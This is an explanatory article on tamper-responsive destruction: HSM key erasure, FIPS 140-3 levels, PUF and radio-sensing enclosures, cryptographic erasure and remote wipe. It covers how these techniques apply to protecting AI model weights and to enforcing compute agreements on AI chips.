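# Tamper-Responsive Destruction of AI Model Weights and Autonomous Hardware

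## What tamper-responsive destruction means

Tamper-responsive destruction means that a device automatically erases its secrets or disables itself when sensors detect someone opening or interfering with it. Banks and armed forces have used the technique for decades. Researchers now propose using it to protect an AI model's weights and the chips that run the model.

IBM's 4769 is a tamper-responsive hardware security module (HSM) that plugs into a server. An HSM is a dedicated device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them, for jobs such as signing documents and processing payments. NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021) places the 4769 at the highest of four levels in FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic hardware that FIPS 140-3 has since replaced. If an intruder cuts into the card, the cut damages a sensing layer around the electronics, and a circuit inside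 clears the key memory. According to the card's security policy (IBM, 2023), this takes less than a millisecond, so the keys are gone before the intruder's tool reaches them. The circuit also erases secrets that the start-up software needs, so the card can no longer start. If the temperature is only moderately outside the operating range, the card keeps its keys and stays in reset until conditions return to normal.

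Any mechanism of this kind has five parts. The asset is what the owner wants to keep from the intruder, here the keys. The boundary is the physical limit the intruder must cross, here the sensing layer. The trigger is the event that sets off the destruction, here penetration of that layer or an extreme of voltage or temperature. The response is the destruction itself, here the erasure of the key memory. Recoverability is what the owner can restore afterwards.

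The owner of an IBM card can recover from the destruction of its keys only by preparing in advance. The card encrypts its users' keys with a wrapping key that stays inside the boundary, then exports the encrypted keys to the host server. Administrators can load a wrapping key into a card, and the card can split a key into components so that nobody holding fewer than the required number learns anything about it. A bank that kept those components can load the wrapping key into a new card and keep using its old encrypted files, which would otherwise be permanently unreadable.

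### Resistance, evidence and response

Advertisements sometimes call such devices "tamper-proof". Engineers treat the word as an aspiration (Smith, 2011, *Tamper Evidence*) and talk about separate techniques that each provide part of the protection.

Three of them sit in one box, the nShield Connect, a network HSM from the security company Entrust. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes baffles behind the air vents, which make it hard to push a tool inside. That is tamper resistance: construction that makes physical interference difficult. A holographic seal shows cuts or tears if someone has lifted the lid, which is tamper evidence, and it is worth something only if an inspector comes to look. Switches under the lid provide the tamper response. When they detect an opening, the unit stops its cryptographic service, alerts the operator and eventually forces a reset to factory settings. The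 owner then needs a quorum of administrator smart cards to restore the keys. (Entrust's *Glossary* counts the detecting and the responding as two separate things, a useful reminder that either can fail without the other.)

An owner can also switch off the lid detection, though Entrust advises against it. The baffles and the seal would remain, but an inspector would learn of an opening only from the broken seal.

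Discovering tampering after the fact is often good enough for cryptographic keys, because they can be replaced. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes the "tattle-tale containers" in which couriers once carried paper keys. If a container arrived with signs of tampering, the recipient knew not to rely on the keys inside. For AI model weights, evidence of a theft comes too late, because the owner cannot make the thief's copy useless by changing the original.

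### Erasing a key, erasing data, disabling and destroying

People use "self-destruct" for at least four different responses, and the differences decide what an intruder can still take.

The IBM card erases keys, a process called zeroization. Under NIST's *zeroization* entry, a key is zeroized only if "no information about its value can be recovered" afterwards. Erasing data means doing the same to everything on a storage medium, and NIST's *media sanitization* entry requires that neither logical methods nor state-of-the-art laboratory techniques can recover the data. In practice, the two differ mostly in how much must be erased. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, while the weights of a leading AI model run to terabytes. At an assumed ten gigabytes a second, overwriting a single terabyte takes 100 seconds, which may be too long if an intruder has already reached the machine.

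Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The owner keeps the bulk data encrypted at all times and, in an emergency, destroys every copy of the key, which makes the data unreadable without overwriting it. The method fails if the owner misses a copy of the key, and it doesn't protect any data that was decrypted in memory when the trigger fired unless the response clears that memory too.

Disablement makes hardware permanently unable to operate, whether or not any data are erased. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest blowing many microscopic fuses on an AI chip after tampering. That would stop anyone from using the chip but would not affect a file on a disk in the same rack. Erasing data can also disable hardware. The IBM card stops working when its secrets are erased, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible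 AI Development* (2025) raises the option of deleting the key that an AI chip needs to start. The chip would be permanently disabled only if no one could load a new key.

Physical destruction is the bluntest of the four. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* mentions an American wartime cipher machine that came with thermite charges, and some military devices still contain charges that destroy their memory chips. Afterwards, neither the enemy nor the owner can recover anything from the chip. The designer also has to make the device safe to ship and to stand next to, which is not a problem when the device only erases a key.

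Many tamper responses destroy very little. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, the company's Luna network HSMs lock when they detect an intrusion or an overheated card, and under the default setting a security officer can clear the condition and return the unit to service. A lock like this causes the owner some downtime but leaves the main secrets in the device, whoever has it.

### Sensors, commands and missing signals

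For centuries, a person had to start the destruction. Naval codebooks were weighted so that they would sink when the crew threw them overboard before capture, and Russian one-time pads used highly flammable paper. Manual destruction failed whenever an attack came as a surprise, so designers automated it. Anderson's chapter describes mechanical cipher machines that erased their key settings when someone opened the case.

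A local sensor needs no network and no human decision, which is its great advantage in a surprise attack, but it cannot distinguish a thief from a technician. In the first hardware security modules (HSMs), the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so a maintenance crew wiped the keys every time it opened the lid to change the batteries. This was tolerable because the keys also existed elsewhere, and custodians loaded them again.

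In a remote wipe, someone who learns of the danger sends a command to erase the data, as an employer might do with a lost phone. That person can consider circumstances that no sensor measures, but somebody has to notice the attack in time and the link to the device has to work. Anyone who can send the command can also misuse it. The IBM card separates commands from tamper response. Administrators can order the firmware to clear keys, but only the hardware can start the erasure that follows tampering. Petrie and colleagues want a similar separation in AI chips, with a self-contained tamper-detection circuit that nobody could trigger remotely.

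A heartbeat trigger fires when an expected signal fails to arrive. The same proposal includes a mild version, in which a supervising processor would block a chip that did not receive a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A thief could not avoid the trigger by cutting the connection, because that would also stop the updates. However, a long network outage or a supplier's bankruptcy could stop them too. Because the trigger cannot distinguish these events from theft, blocking the chip until the next update arrives is tolerable, but burning it out would be much harder to justify.

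### Model weights, accelerators and RAND's security levels

AI models like those behind chatbots consist largely of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous quantity of text and other data until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. Its calculations run on accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The weights have to be in the accelerators' memory while the model runs.

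Developers guard the weights in particular because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and to have enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

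RAND's report is the origin of the "security levels" that now run through the debate. Each level names the attacker that a system should be able to withstand, and each includes the measures of the levels below it:

- Security Level 1: amateurs.
- Security Level 2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts.
- Security Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Security Level 4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
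- Security Level 5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

"Security Level 5", or SL5, means that a developer could plausibly claim to stop the world's best-equipped intelligence services when they are trying their hardest. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and recommended developing devices like hardware security modules (HSMs) with an interface made for AI. A draft SL5 standard has since appeared. Some experts RAND consulted doubted that any system would ever seriously hinder such an attacker, while others thought the Level 3 measures would already suffice.

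Building an HSM for AI is a much larger engineering problem than building a card that holds keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators, or a whole rack or more. Each boundary must let heat out and let data through at very high speed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem as unsolved and reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

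### Three situations in AI

Proposals for destruction in AI answer three different threats, and a mechanism that suits one can be useless or harmful in another.

Most of RAND's report concerns covert theft of weights. It lists 38 ways to get at the weights, and 31 of them fall outside its category of physical access, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and bribed employees. None of these requires opening a case, so a tamper sensor would never fire. Erasing the original after a copy has left doesn't help either. The weights have to be encrypted beforehand wherever they are outside a secure boundary, with the key held inside it, so that a stolen file is useless on its own. Key erasure then protects against a thief who attacks the hardware that holds the key. Since the developer is probably serving customers from the same weights, the erasure should be limited in scope and the developer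 should be able to restore access afterward. Burning out the accelerators as well would be expensive and would do very little more to keep the weights secret.

When a site or a machine is seized, as in the armed break-ins and military takeovers on RAND's list, the intruder makes no attempt at secrecy. Staff may be absent or under duress, the power may be off, and the intruder may have months to work on whatever is left. Erasure therefore has to be fast and must not depend on anyone staying at a keyboard. A sensor can trigger it, as can a command sent before the site falls. If no command comes in time, the loss of a heartbeat signal can trigger it. Whoever captures the accelerators can run other models on them, so there is a case for disabling them as well as erasing the keys. Any backup has to be kept at another site. RAND's Level 5 benchmark rules out alternative ways of retrieving keys,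 which denies the captor a second route to the weights but also leaves the owner dependent on having another protected copy elsewhere.

In the remaining situation, the suspected intruder is the chip's lawful holder. For example, states might agree to limit the computing power used to train a model. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would enclose each accelerator with a second processor that can report on the accelerator's use and, if the parties wish, enforce the limit. The main asset to protect is the private key the chip uses to sign its reports. If the holder opens the enclosure, erasing that key prevents the chip from signing false reports that the other side would believe.

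However, a chip that has lost its key could still compute. If an agreement only requires trustworthy reports, losing the key may be enough, because the other parties can see that the chip has stopped reporting. If the agreement limits what chips may do, the holder would gain an unrestricted accelerator by breaking the chip open, which is why the proposal includes the optional fuses. A bank should be able to restore its own HSM, but a holder who could restore a tampered chip alone would defeat the agreement, so repair or replacement has to involve the other parties. If the parties allow inspectors to visit, they may not need destruction at all. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats a tamper-evident enclosure as an alternative for some threats. A false alarm from a seal would lead to an inspection instead of destroying an accelerator, as a fuse would.

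## Key erasure in hardware security modules

Hardware security modules (HSMs) are the oldest civilian example of a device that destroys its own secrets. Their version of the problem is easy because the secret is tiny, the box around it is small, and hardly anyone has a good reason to open it. Buyers can also compare modules using a public standard, first published in 1994 as FIPS 140-1 and written by a working group from government and industry. According to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of today's FIPS 140-3, the group defined four levels to cover data ranging from low-value office records to million-dollar transfers and data on which lives depend, and locations ranging from guarded buildings to places with no protection at all.

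### From a cut in the mesh to an empty memory

The enclosure of a high-end module usually contains a mesh of fine electrical tracks that surrounds the electronics. A monitoring circuit measures the tracks continuously. A drill that cuts a track interrupts the current, and a tool that touches two tracks can short them. The public security policy for IBM's 4769 card (IBM, 2021) lists both events among those that make the card erase itself. The card needs no outside monitoring.

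The module also needs temperature and voltage sensors, because electronics can malfunction outside their normal operating range and an intruder may try to push them there. The 4769 goes into reset but keeps its keys below about 0 °C or above about 83 °C, and it erases them below about −38 °C or above about 90 °C. If the cooling failed in a server room, the card would stop working at about 83 °C but wouldn't erase its keys unless it warmed by about another 7 °C.

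A battery keeps all these sensors running when the server is off or the card is in transit. If the battery ran flat, an intruder could open the card without triggering them. IBM therefore designed the card to erase its secrets once the voltage falls below a set limit, much as it would if someone drilled into it. A warning comes first, and IBM tells owners to replace the battery as soon as possible. An owner who ignores the warning loses the keys without any attack, which is one of several ways they can be erased by accident.

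The circuit can get by with erasing a very small memory. Envieta's (2020) policy for its QFlex HSM describes a battery-backed memory of 64 bytes, enough for two 256-bit keys. This is enough because one master key can encrypt all the others, as the wrapping key does in IBM's card, and the encrypted keys can stay in ordinary storage.

IBM's card also erases the private key it uses to prove to outsiders that it is genuine and has not been tampered with. An intruder who later repaired the enclosure could not pass the card off as intact. The AI chips that Petrie and colleagues propose would erase their signing keys for the same reason.

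IBM's design separates commands from the tamper response, the card's most destructive response, with one narrow exception. An authorised command can trigger that response without any intrusion and leave the card inoperable. Each such command is unique and requires IBM's help to create, and IBM doesn't expect a typical owner ever to use one.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 itself is short. NIST adopted the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for most of the technical content. Readers have to pay for that standard, and a 2025 edition has since replaced the 2012 one, according to the encyclopaedia entry *ISO/IEC 19790*.

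Two free documents explain what the levels mean for hardware. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for companies that build products around its processors, summarises the final requirements. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) is more detailed, but NIST retired that draft and the final standard is stricter in places. For example, the final standard requires protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage from Level 3, rather than only at Level 4 as in the draft.

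| Level | Physical protection | Automatic response to intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure, vents that block probes, and protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Immediate zeroization when someone opens a cover or door |
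| 4 | Detection around the whole enclosure, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Immediate zeroization when someone penetrates the enclosure |

Automatic erasure therefore begins at Level 3, where the draft requires an erasure circuit only if the module has a door, a removable cover or a maintenance access point. A module sealed in a solid block of hard resin has nothing to open, so it can rely on the resin instead. A buyer can't tell from "Level 3" on a data sheet whether the module would erase its keys if someone drilled into it.

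Level 4 closes most of that gap by requiring modules to detect intrusion from every direction. The draft describes such modules as useful in places without any physical protection. It also allows a single chip to qualify without a detection circuit if its coating is so hard and so firmly attached that removing it would probably ruin the chip.

A module that erases its keys must still show marks when someone has attacked it. NIST wrote in the draft, "Tamper detection and tamper response are not substitutes for tamper evidence." If the response fails, a scratched case may be the owner's only sign that someone has read the keys.

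As AMD explains, the standard requires the tamper response to destroy only unprotected secrets, so keys that the module has properly encrypted may remain. The draft requires the module to finish erasing before anyone could recover the data after the tampering is detected. It sets no limit in milliseconds, so the acceptable delay depends on how fast an attacker could work. At Level 1, a person may zeroize the module by following a procedure, as NIST clarified in September 2025 in its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. A module that has to respond to a break-in cannot depend on a person to do this.

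The draft also requires a module to erase all its critical secrets whenever anyone, even a technician, opens its maintenance access. IBM avoided this difficulty by giving the 4769 no maintenance access. That is sensible for a card the owner can replace, but much harder to do in a machine that needs regular repair.

### After the alarm

Manufacturers disagree about what should happen once a module has detected tampering, and the choice determines what a thief ends up holding.

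After a severe event, IBM's card is permanently disabled. Someone who steals it along with every administrator's credentials still cannot recover its secrets, because those secrets no longer exist.

Luna HSMs from Thales respond to tampering by locking, which leaves the keys inside. Thales' *Tamper Protection* acknowledges that an attacker with unlimited resources and a well-equipped laboratory might get through the physical protection, but says the attacker could not decipher the contents without the owner's password or physical authentication keys. Thales makes the owner responsible for ensuring that nobody ever obtains both the module and those credentials. A bank with guards and separate safes can probably do that, but the assurance is weaker at a site where an armed group might capture the staff together with the machines.

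Envieta replaced its card's single tamper response with a graded one. The first version had one battery-backed memory, which held the key that protects the rest of the storage. The revised version has two, one for a "recoverable" tamper key and one for a "non-recoverable" one, and uses both keys to mask the storage key. A signal from outside the module, which might come from a switch in the server's case, clears only the recoverable key. The card then waits until an officer restores that key or resets the card to its factory state.

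Such a design lets a manufacturer connect an unreliable sensor to a reversible response and reserve permanent destruction for stronger evidence. IBM's two temperature limits follow the same logic. However, somebody must be able to reverse the response, and an intruder can bribe or threaten that person. An owner with a good backup elsewhere has less need for a reversible response, because losing one card then only costs money.

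### Meshes, fingerprints and radio waves

IBM's early secure coprocessors were small general-purpose computers inside tamper-responsive enclosures, so owners could run programs alongside the keys stored there. IBM (2000) offered its 4758 in versions with the same base hardware but different physical security. Under FIPS 140-1, Model 1 was at Level 4 and Model 13 at Level 3. IBM planned a faster pair, Models 2 and 23, with the same division between them. In Model 23, a contact on the cover performed most of the tamper detection that a mesh performed in the stronger version. A cover contact can detect someone lifting the lid, but not necessarily a hole drilled elsewhere.

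This history shows that a sealed boundary can contain a working computer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect more than a key. But the follow-on model had only a 99 MHz processor and 32K of battery-backed memory, far less than an AI model needs.

A mesh with a battery responds within milliseconds and also works in storage and transit. However, the battery ages, the sensors must run constantly, and the key is always held in memory, where it remains if the erasure circuit fails.

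Researchers have tried to remove that weakness by deriving the key from the enclosure itself. Small manufacturing variations make every mesh slightly different, and a circuit can measure these differences as a fingerprint. Engineers call an object with such a fingerprint a physically unclonable function, or PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes such an enclosure. At start-up, the device measures the electrical capacitance between the tracks of the mesh, computes a key from the result, and uses it to decrypt the other keys. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer compute the right key. Because that key isn't stored anywhere while the device is off, there is nothing to erase, and the enclosure doesn't need a battery to guard it.

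Heat and ageing also change the measurements. The device has to correct small deviations, or the owner would be locked out on a hot day, but every correction also helps an intruder. Suppose the device can correct ten changed readings out of a hundred. It will keep working after a hot day changes eight of them, but also after an intruder drills a small hole that changes six. The 2022 paper calls this a "dilemma" and approaches it with the wiretap channel, a model from information theory in which someone with a good signal can read a message but an eavesdropper with a worse signal can't. Here the intact enclosure supplies the good signal and the damaged enclosure the worse one. The method can work only if damage reliably disturbs the readings more than heat and ageing do.

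A PUF also does little for a device that is already running, because the key is by then in memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that generating the key might take seconds, too long to stop some attacks, whereas active sensing responds in something closer to milliseconds. The obvious solution is to use both, with the PUF protecting the device while it is off and the sensors protecting it while it is on. One published design, B-TREPID, takes this approach and is described in its full title as a "batteryless tamper-resistant envelope with a PUF and integrity detection". *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites B-TREPID but still deals with the theory of how much protection such enclosures can give.

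Radio sensing is an alternative to wrapping a mesh around a whole computer, which is awkward. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a device that sends radio waves through the inside of its own metal case and measures how they arrive. A foreign object changes the pattern of reflections. The method can cover a large volume with a few antennas and doesn't require fine tracks on every surface. But anything that moves inside the case, such as a fan, changes the reflections too. There is also less evidence for radio sensing than for meshes. When *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reviewed it in 2025, researchers had tested the prototype's detection only on metal probes.

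*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel that can electronically change how it reflects radio waves, so the device can examine its interior under many different reflection patterns. The paper also uses three criteria from the hardware security researcher Vincent Immler that apply to any of these designs: a detection system should catch as many attacks as possible, including attacks on itself; it should not trigger under the legitimate conditions its designers expect; and it should be manufacturable with moderate skill and equipment. Meshes meet the third criterion well enough to be sold commercially. Radio and PUF enclosures have yet to be proven on the first two over years of use outside the laboratory.

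Other sensors measure vibration or light. They are simple and cover different weaknesses, so a designer can use several at once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a distributed network in which each sensor can trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by defeating one part. However, each added sensor also raises the risk of accidental erasure, because a fault in any one of them can destroy the keys.

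*Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes materials that permanently change shape when someone tampers with a chip's packaging. They need no power, so they work while a device is switched off or disconnected, for instance on its way through a supply chain that the buyer doesn't trust. However, they cannot erase a key, and they act only as an improved seal that someone still has to inspect.

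### What certification covers and what researchers have broken

A manufacturer that wants a FIPS certificate pays an accredited independent laboratory to test its module. A joint programme of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then validates the module. The tests cover eleven areas, including physical security, key management, operator roles and the module's self-tests. For physical security, evaluators can use a companion specification from ISO/IEC (2015), which surveys attacks ranging from those that need hardly any skill to those that need trained people and considerable resources.

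NIST describes the aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, which becomes harder as the protected data becomes more valuable. An enclosure that makes it unprofitable to steal a bank's payment keys may not be strong enough to protect something a foreign government badly wants. NIST also warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and leaves the owner to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

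NIST has moved the 4769's certificate to its historical list because FIPS 140-2 is being phased out, and it scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to follow after 21 September 2026. The change matters to government agencies buying equipment for new systems, but it does not mean that anyone has broken the card, and the mesh works as well as before.

A certificate may cover only part of a hardware security module. IBM's 2021 Level 4 policy for the 4769 covers the hardware and the lowest layers of its internal software, but not the operating system and applications, which do the work the customer bought the card for. If the owner runs them, the card is no longer operating as the validated module, and they need their own validation. IBM argues that the lowest layers stay secure even if the software above them is untrustworthy. IBM's Level 4 policy for the newer 4770 also covers the firmware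 through which applications use the keys.

This limited scope also explains why a successful attack through software doesn't count against the enclosure. An HSM has to accept commands, and a flaw in its software can allow some sequence of permitted commands to reveal a key. The attacker never touches the mesh, the temperature stays normal and the battery stays charged, so the sensors work correctly but none of them fires. The physical rating is still accurate even though the key has been lost. An argument for tamper response that cites the record of HSMs should therefore assess the enclosure and the command interface separately, because a strong enclosure doesn't protect a key that the interface can reveal.

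Some physical attacks do not breach the enclosure, so a mesh does not detect them. An observer may be able to learn something about a key from a device's power consumption or the signals it emits. NIST names requirements for such non-invasive attacks as the major change in FIPS 140-3, so a certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 provides less assurance against them.

The clearest recent public breaks involve devices with less physical protection than an HSM. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks that extract secrets from trusted execution environments, the protected areas of ordinary server processors, if the attacker has physical access to the machine. These environments are supposed to keep data secret from other software on the same machine and from whoever operates it. They rely on encryption inside the processor, with no tamper-sensing envelope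 around the server, so their security depends partly on how well the data centre is guarded, whereas an HSM has a protective mesh. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix for the attacks would require changes to the processors' hardware, and that waiting for one was not realistic as of 2026.

Sensors built into chips have also been attacked. *NonSense: On the (In)security of FPGA Anti-tamper Sensors* (2026) concerns those in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure. Their security matters because manufacturers offer FPGAs as a foundation for secure products. AMD, for example, sells a monitoring block that can detect activity on a chip's debugging port and clear its battery-backed key, but leaves the coating and enclosure to the company that builds the final device. If that company relies on the chip's sensors and spends less on the enclosure,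 a weakness in the sensors could leave the key with no other protection.

The record of the best mesh enclosures is harder to judge. *Anti-Tamper Radio* reported in 2021 that manufacturers still tended to rely on secrecy to protect their designs, and that little detail about the systems or attacks on them was public. The absence of published breaks is much stronger evidence of security when outsiders can buy a device, study its design and report what they find. Buyers of these enclosures have to rely largely on the testing laboratory and the manufacturer.

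## Cryptographic erasure and remote wipe

A hardware security module can destroy its secrets in under a millisecond because they fit into a few dozen bytes. With cryptographic erasure, the owner of a full drive or a rack of drives can erase it almost as quickly, because the data is already encrypted and only the key must be destroyed. The main US guidance on the method is NIST SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). Revision 2 replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025, and the draft released that July explains how the method works and when to avoid it.

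### One key for a whole drive

A self-encrypting drive is the simplest example. Its controller, a small computer that manages the storage chips, holds a random key. The controller uses this key to encrypt all data it writes to the chips and decrypt it when reading it back, and the user cannot turn this off. In a well-designed drive, a second key that depends on the user's password encrypts the first, so the user can change the password without re-encrypting all the data.

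To erase the drive, the owner sends it a command, and the controller destroys either the data key or the key that encrypts the data key. The encrypted data stay on the chips, but nobody can decrypt them. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that this erasure typically takes a fraction of a second.

The data left behind are only as safe as the encryption. An intruder without the key can try to guess it or look for a weakness in the algorithm. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final guidelines require algorithms with a security strength of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one.

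A drive can also hold several keys, each for a different region. A data centre might store several customers' files on one drive and destroy only the key of a customer who leaves. An AI developer could retire one model's weights in the same way. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole device where possible, because software may have copied sensitive data outside its region without anyone noticing. For rented cloud storage, destroying the key may be the only real option, since the customer can't access the physical drives.

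Physical force does not reliably destroy data. Chandramouli and Hibbard mention shooting a hole through a storage device as an emergency procedure, but warn that parts of the device may still be readable in a laboratory. They advise against shredding electronic media for anything except the least sensitive data. They suggest combining methods, such as destroying the encryption key at a user's desk before sending the drive away for further treatment.

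### When destroying the key is not enough

Cryptographic erasure can fail if the drive ever held the data in readable form. If a developer copies a model's weights to an unencrypted drive and later turns on encryption, destroying the key makes the encrypted copy useless, but fragments of the original copy may remain on the chips. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erasure for such a drive unless someone properly erased it before turning on encryption. They also rule it out if nobody knows the drive's history.

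The owner must also destroy every copy of the key. Companies back up their keys or deposit them with a third party (escrow) so that they don't lose their data if hardware fails. Encryption software often stores keys in the file system or in other places that programs can read. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept software encryption for quickly wiping a lost phone, but they want a second erasure method unless the owner is confident of having destroyed every copy of the key.

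NIST's guidance is mainly for organisations that are disposing of or reusing equipment and no longer need the data on it. A company defending itself against theft usually wants its data back, so it needs a copy of the key to survive somewhere. For that company, the condition becomes that no copy survives within the thief's reach. A backup key in a safe at another site would meet this condition, but one on a server in the next rack would not if an armed group had taken the building.

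The controller also has to be able to erase the exact place where it stored the key. This is hard on flash memory, which solid-state drives and phones use, because flash cannot replace data in place. When a user overwrites a file, the controller writes the new version somewhere else and treats the old location as free, but the old version stays there until the controller erases that block. An overwritten key can remain in memory in the same way.

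### What researchers found inside erased drives

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested whether erasure methods designed for magnetic hard drives worked on flash. They wrote a recognisable pattern to each drive, ran an erasure method, took the drive apart and read the chips directly. The equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build. When they stored 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 leftover copies of some files.

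The researchers collected 12 drives, eight of which reported that they supported a standard built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four erased everything. Two failed unless their firmware had recently restarted, but they reported the failure. The last reported success, but all its data was still in place and a computer could still open its file system.

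Other methods did no better:

- Overwriting the entire drive twice was usually enough, but on one drive about a gigabyte survived 20 passes. On some drives a single pass in random order would have taken more than 100 hours.
- None of the 13 published protocols for overwriting a single file worked in every trial, and in the worst case, on a USB drive, about 85% of the data remained.
- A degausser, a machine that wipes hard drives with a strong magnetic field, left the data intact on all seven flash chips the team put through it.

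The encrypting drive carried out its erase command in less than a second. However, encrypted data look the same on the chips whether or not the key still exists, so taking the drive apart could not show whether the key was gone. Wei and colleagues had seen manufacturers get simpler commands wrong, so they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would erase keys properly. They pointed to a method in which the drive first destroys the key, for speed, and then erases every block of storage, which an inspector can check.

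The twelve early drives show that a device can report a successful erasure that never happened. An owner relying on that report during a theft would have no time to take the drive apart to check the result. The sample is too small and too old to establish how often erasure fails on drives made today.

Encryption became standard on many later drives, but manufacturers did not always implement it properly. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of several drives from three manufacturers that together made about 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They could recover all the data on many of the models without knowing any password. In some designs the encryption key did not depend on the password, so everything needed to decrypt the data was already on the drive.

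BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, switched off its own encryption by default when a drive advertised that it could encrypt data itself, so many users were relying on the drive's encryption without having chosen to. Meijer and van Gastel noted that the existing compliance tests could not have caught the flaws, because they only checked whether a drive responded correctly to certain sequences of commands.

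The manufacturers confirmed the problems. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, while Samsung updated two portable models and advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. Another manufacturer, Seagate, told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its own self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these threats.

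Most of these flaws concern drives that still hold their keys, so they aren't evidence that erasure fails. One flaw, however, could make it fail. If a drive first stores its key unprotected and later replaces it with a password-protected version, flash memory may keep the unprotected original. A command that destroyed only the newer version would leave the older one for a thief to find. The findings also matter to any owner who cannot erase a stolen drive in time, because only the drive's encryption then protects the data.

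### What NIST asks for now

Revision 2 puts more weight on trust in the manufacturer. For most erasure techniques, NIST has replaced its own instructions with references to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for erasing storage), US National Security Agency specifications, or an organisation's own approved standard. But it expanded its guidance on cryptographic erasure, which now covers more types of keys, explains when an owner may be able to rely on keys managed outside the device, and recommends destroying keys by the zeroization rules of ISO/IEC 19790, the standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based.

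In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard told owners to seek assurance from the vendor about how a drive implements cryptographic erasure, and to use only encryption modules validated under FIPS 140. After an erasure, owners would check that the tool had finished and look for errors. They would need to read back samples of the drive only if their organisation required it. BitRaser says the final version requires organisations to keep detailed records of each cryptographic erasure, including the encryption settings, how they handled the keys and any errors.

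This is workable for an office retiring thousands of laptops. It offers less to an owner who faces a capable thief, since a check that relied only on the completion message would have passed the drive in Wei and colleagues' study that reported success with its data intact. Validation of the encryption module helps, but as with hardware security modules, it covers only the part of the product that the laboratory tested. An owner with a lot at stake could reasonably buy several drives of the same model and have a laboratory examine how they handle keys before relying on them.

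### Ordering an erasure from a distance

A remote wipe combines cryptographic erasure with a command sent over a network. Apple says that wiping one of its devices destroys all the keys in "effaceable storage", which makes all the user's data unreadable. Effaceable storage is a small area of memory that the device can address and erase directly, so old keys don't survive elsewhere on the flash chips.

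A remote wipe command can reach a device by three routes. A company can enrol its phones and computers in a mobile device management service, which lets administrators configure, lock and erase them. An individual can send the command through iCloud, Apple's online service. If an organisation connects iPhones and iPads to its email through Microsoft Exchange ActiveSync, it can send the command from Microsoft's administration tools, and users can send it from Outlook on the web.

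In each case, the device accepts the wipe command because someone previously enrolled it in a management service or signed in to an account on it. To erase a phone through iCloud, for example, the owner signs in with the same Apple Account that the phone uses. Anyone who can sign in to the account or the management service can therefore wipe the device, including an intruder with a stolen password.

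Apple also doesn't let an administrator fully erase an iPhone that an employee has connected through User Enrollment, a form of management meant for people's own phones. This protects the employee's photographs from the company, but the company can't erase the whole phone if someone steals it.

Older Macs and older versions of their operating system don't all support the same kind of erasure. If a Mac cannot perform the normal erasure, by default it uses an older method that Apple calls "obliteration", after which someone has to reinstall the operating system before the machine can be used. Administrators can forbid this fallback, so that the Mac returns an error and keeps its data instead. They can also check in advance whether the normal method will work. An administrator would probably prefer obliteration to an error if a laptop were stolen, but the error would be better if it were only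 changing hands within the office.

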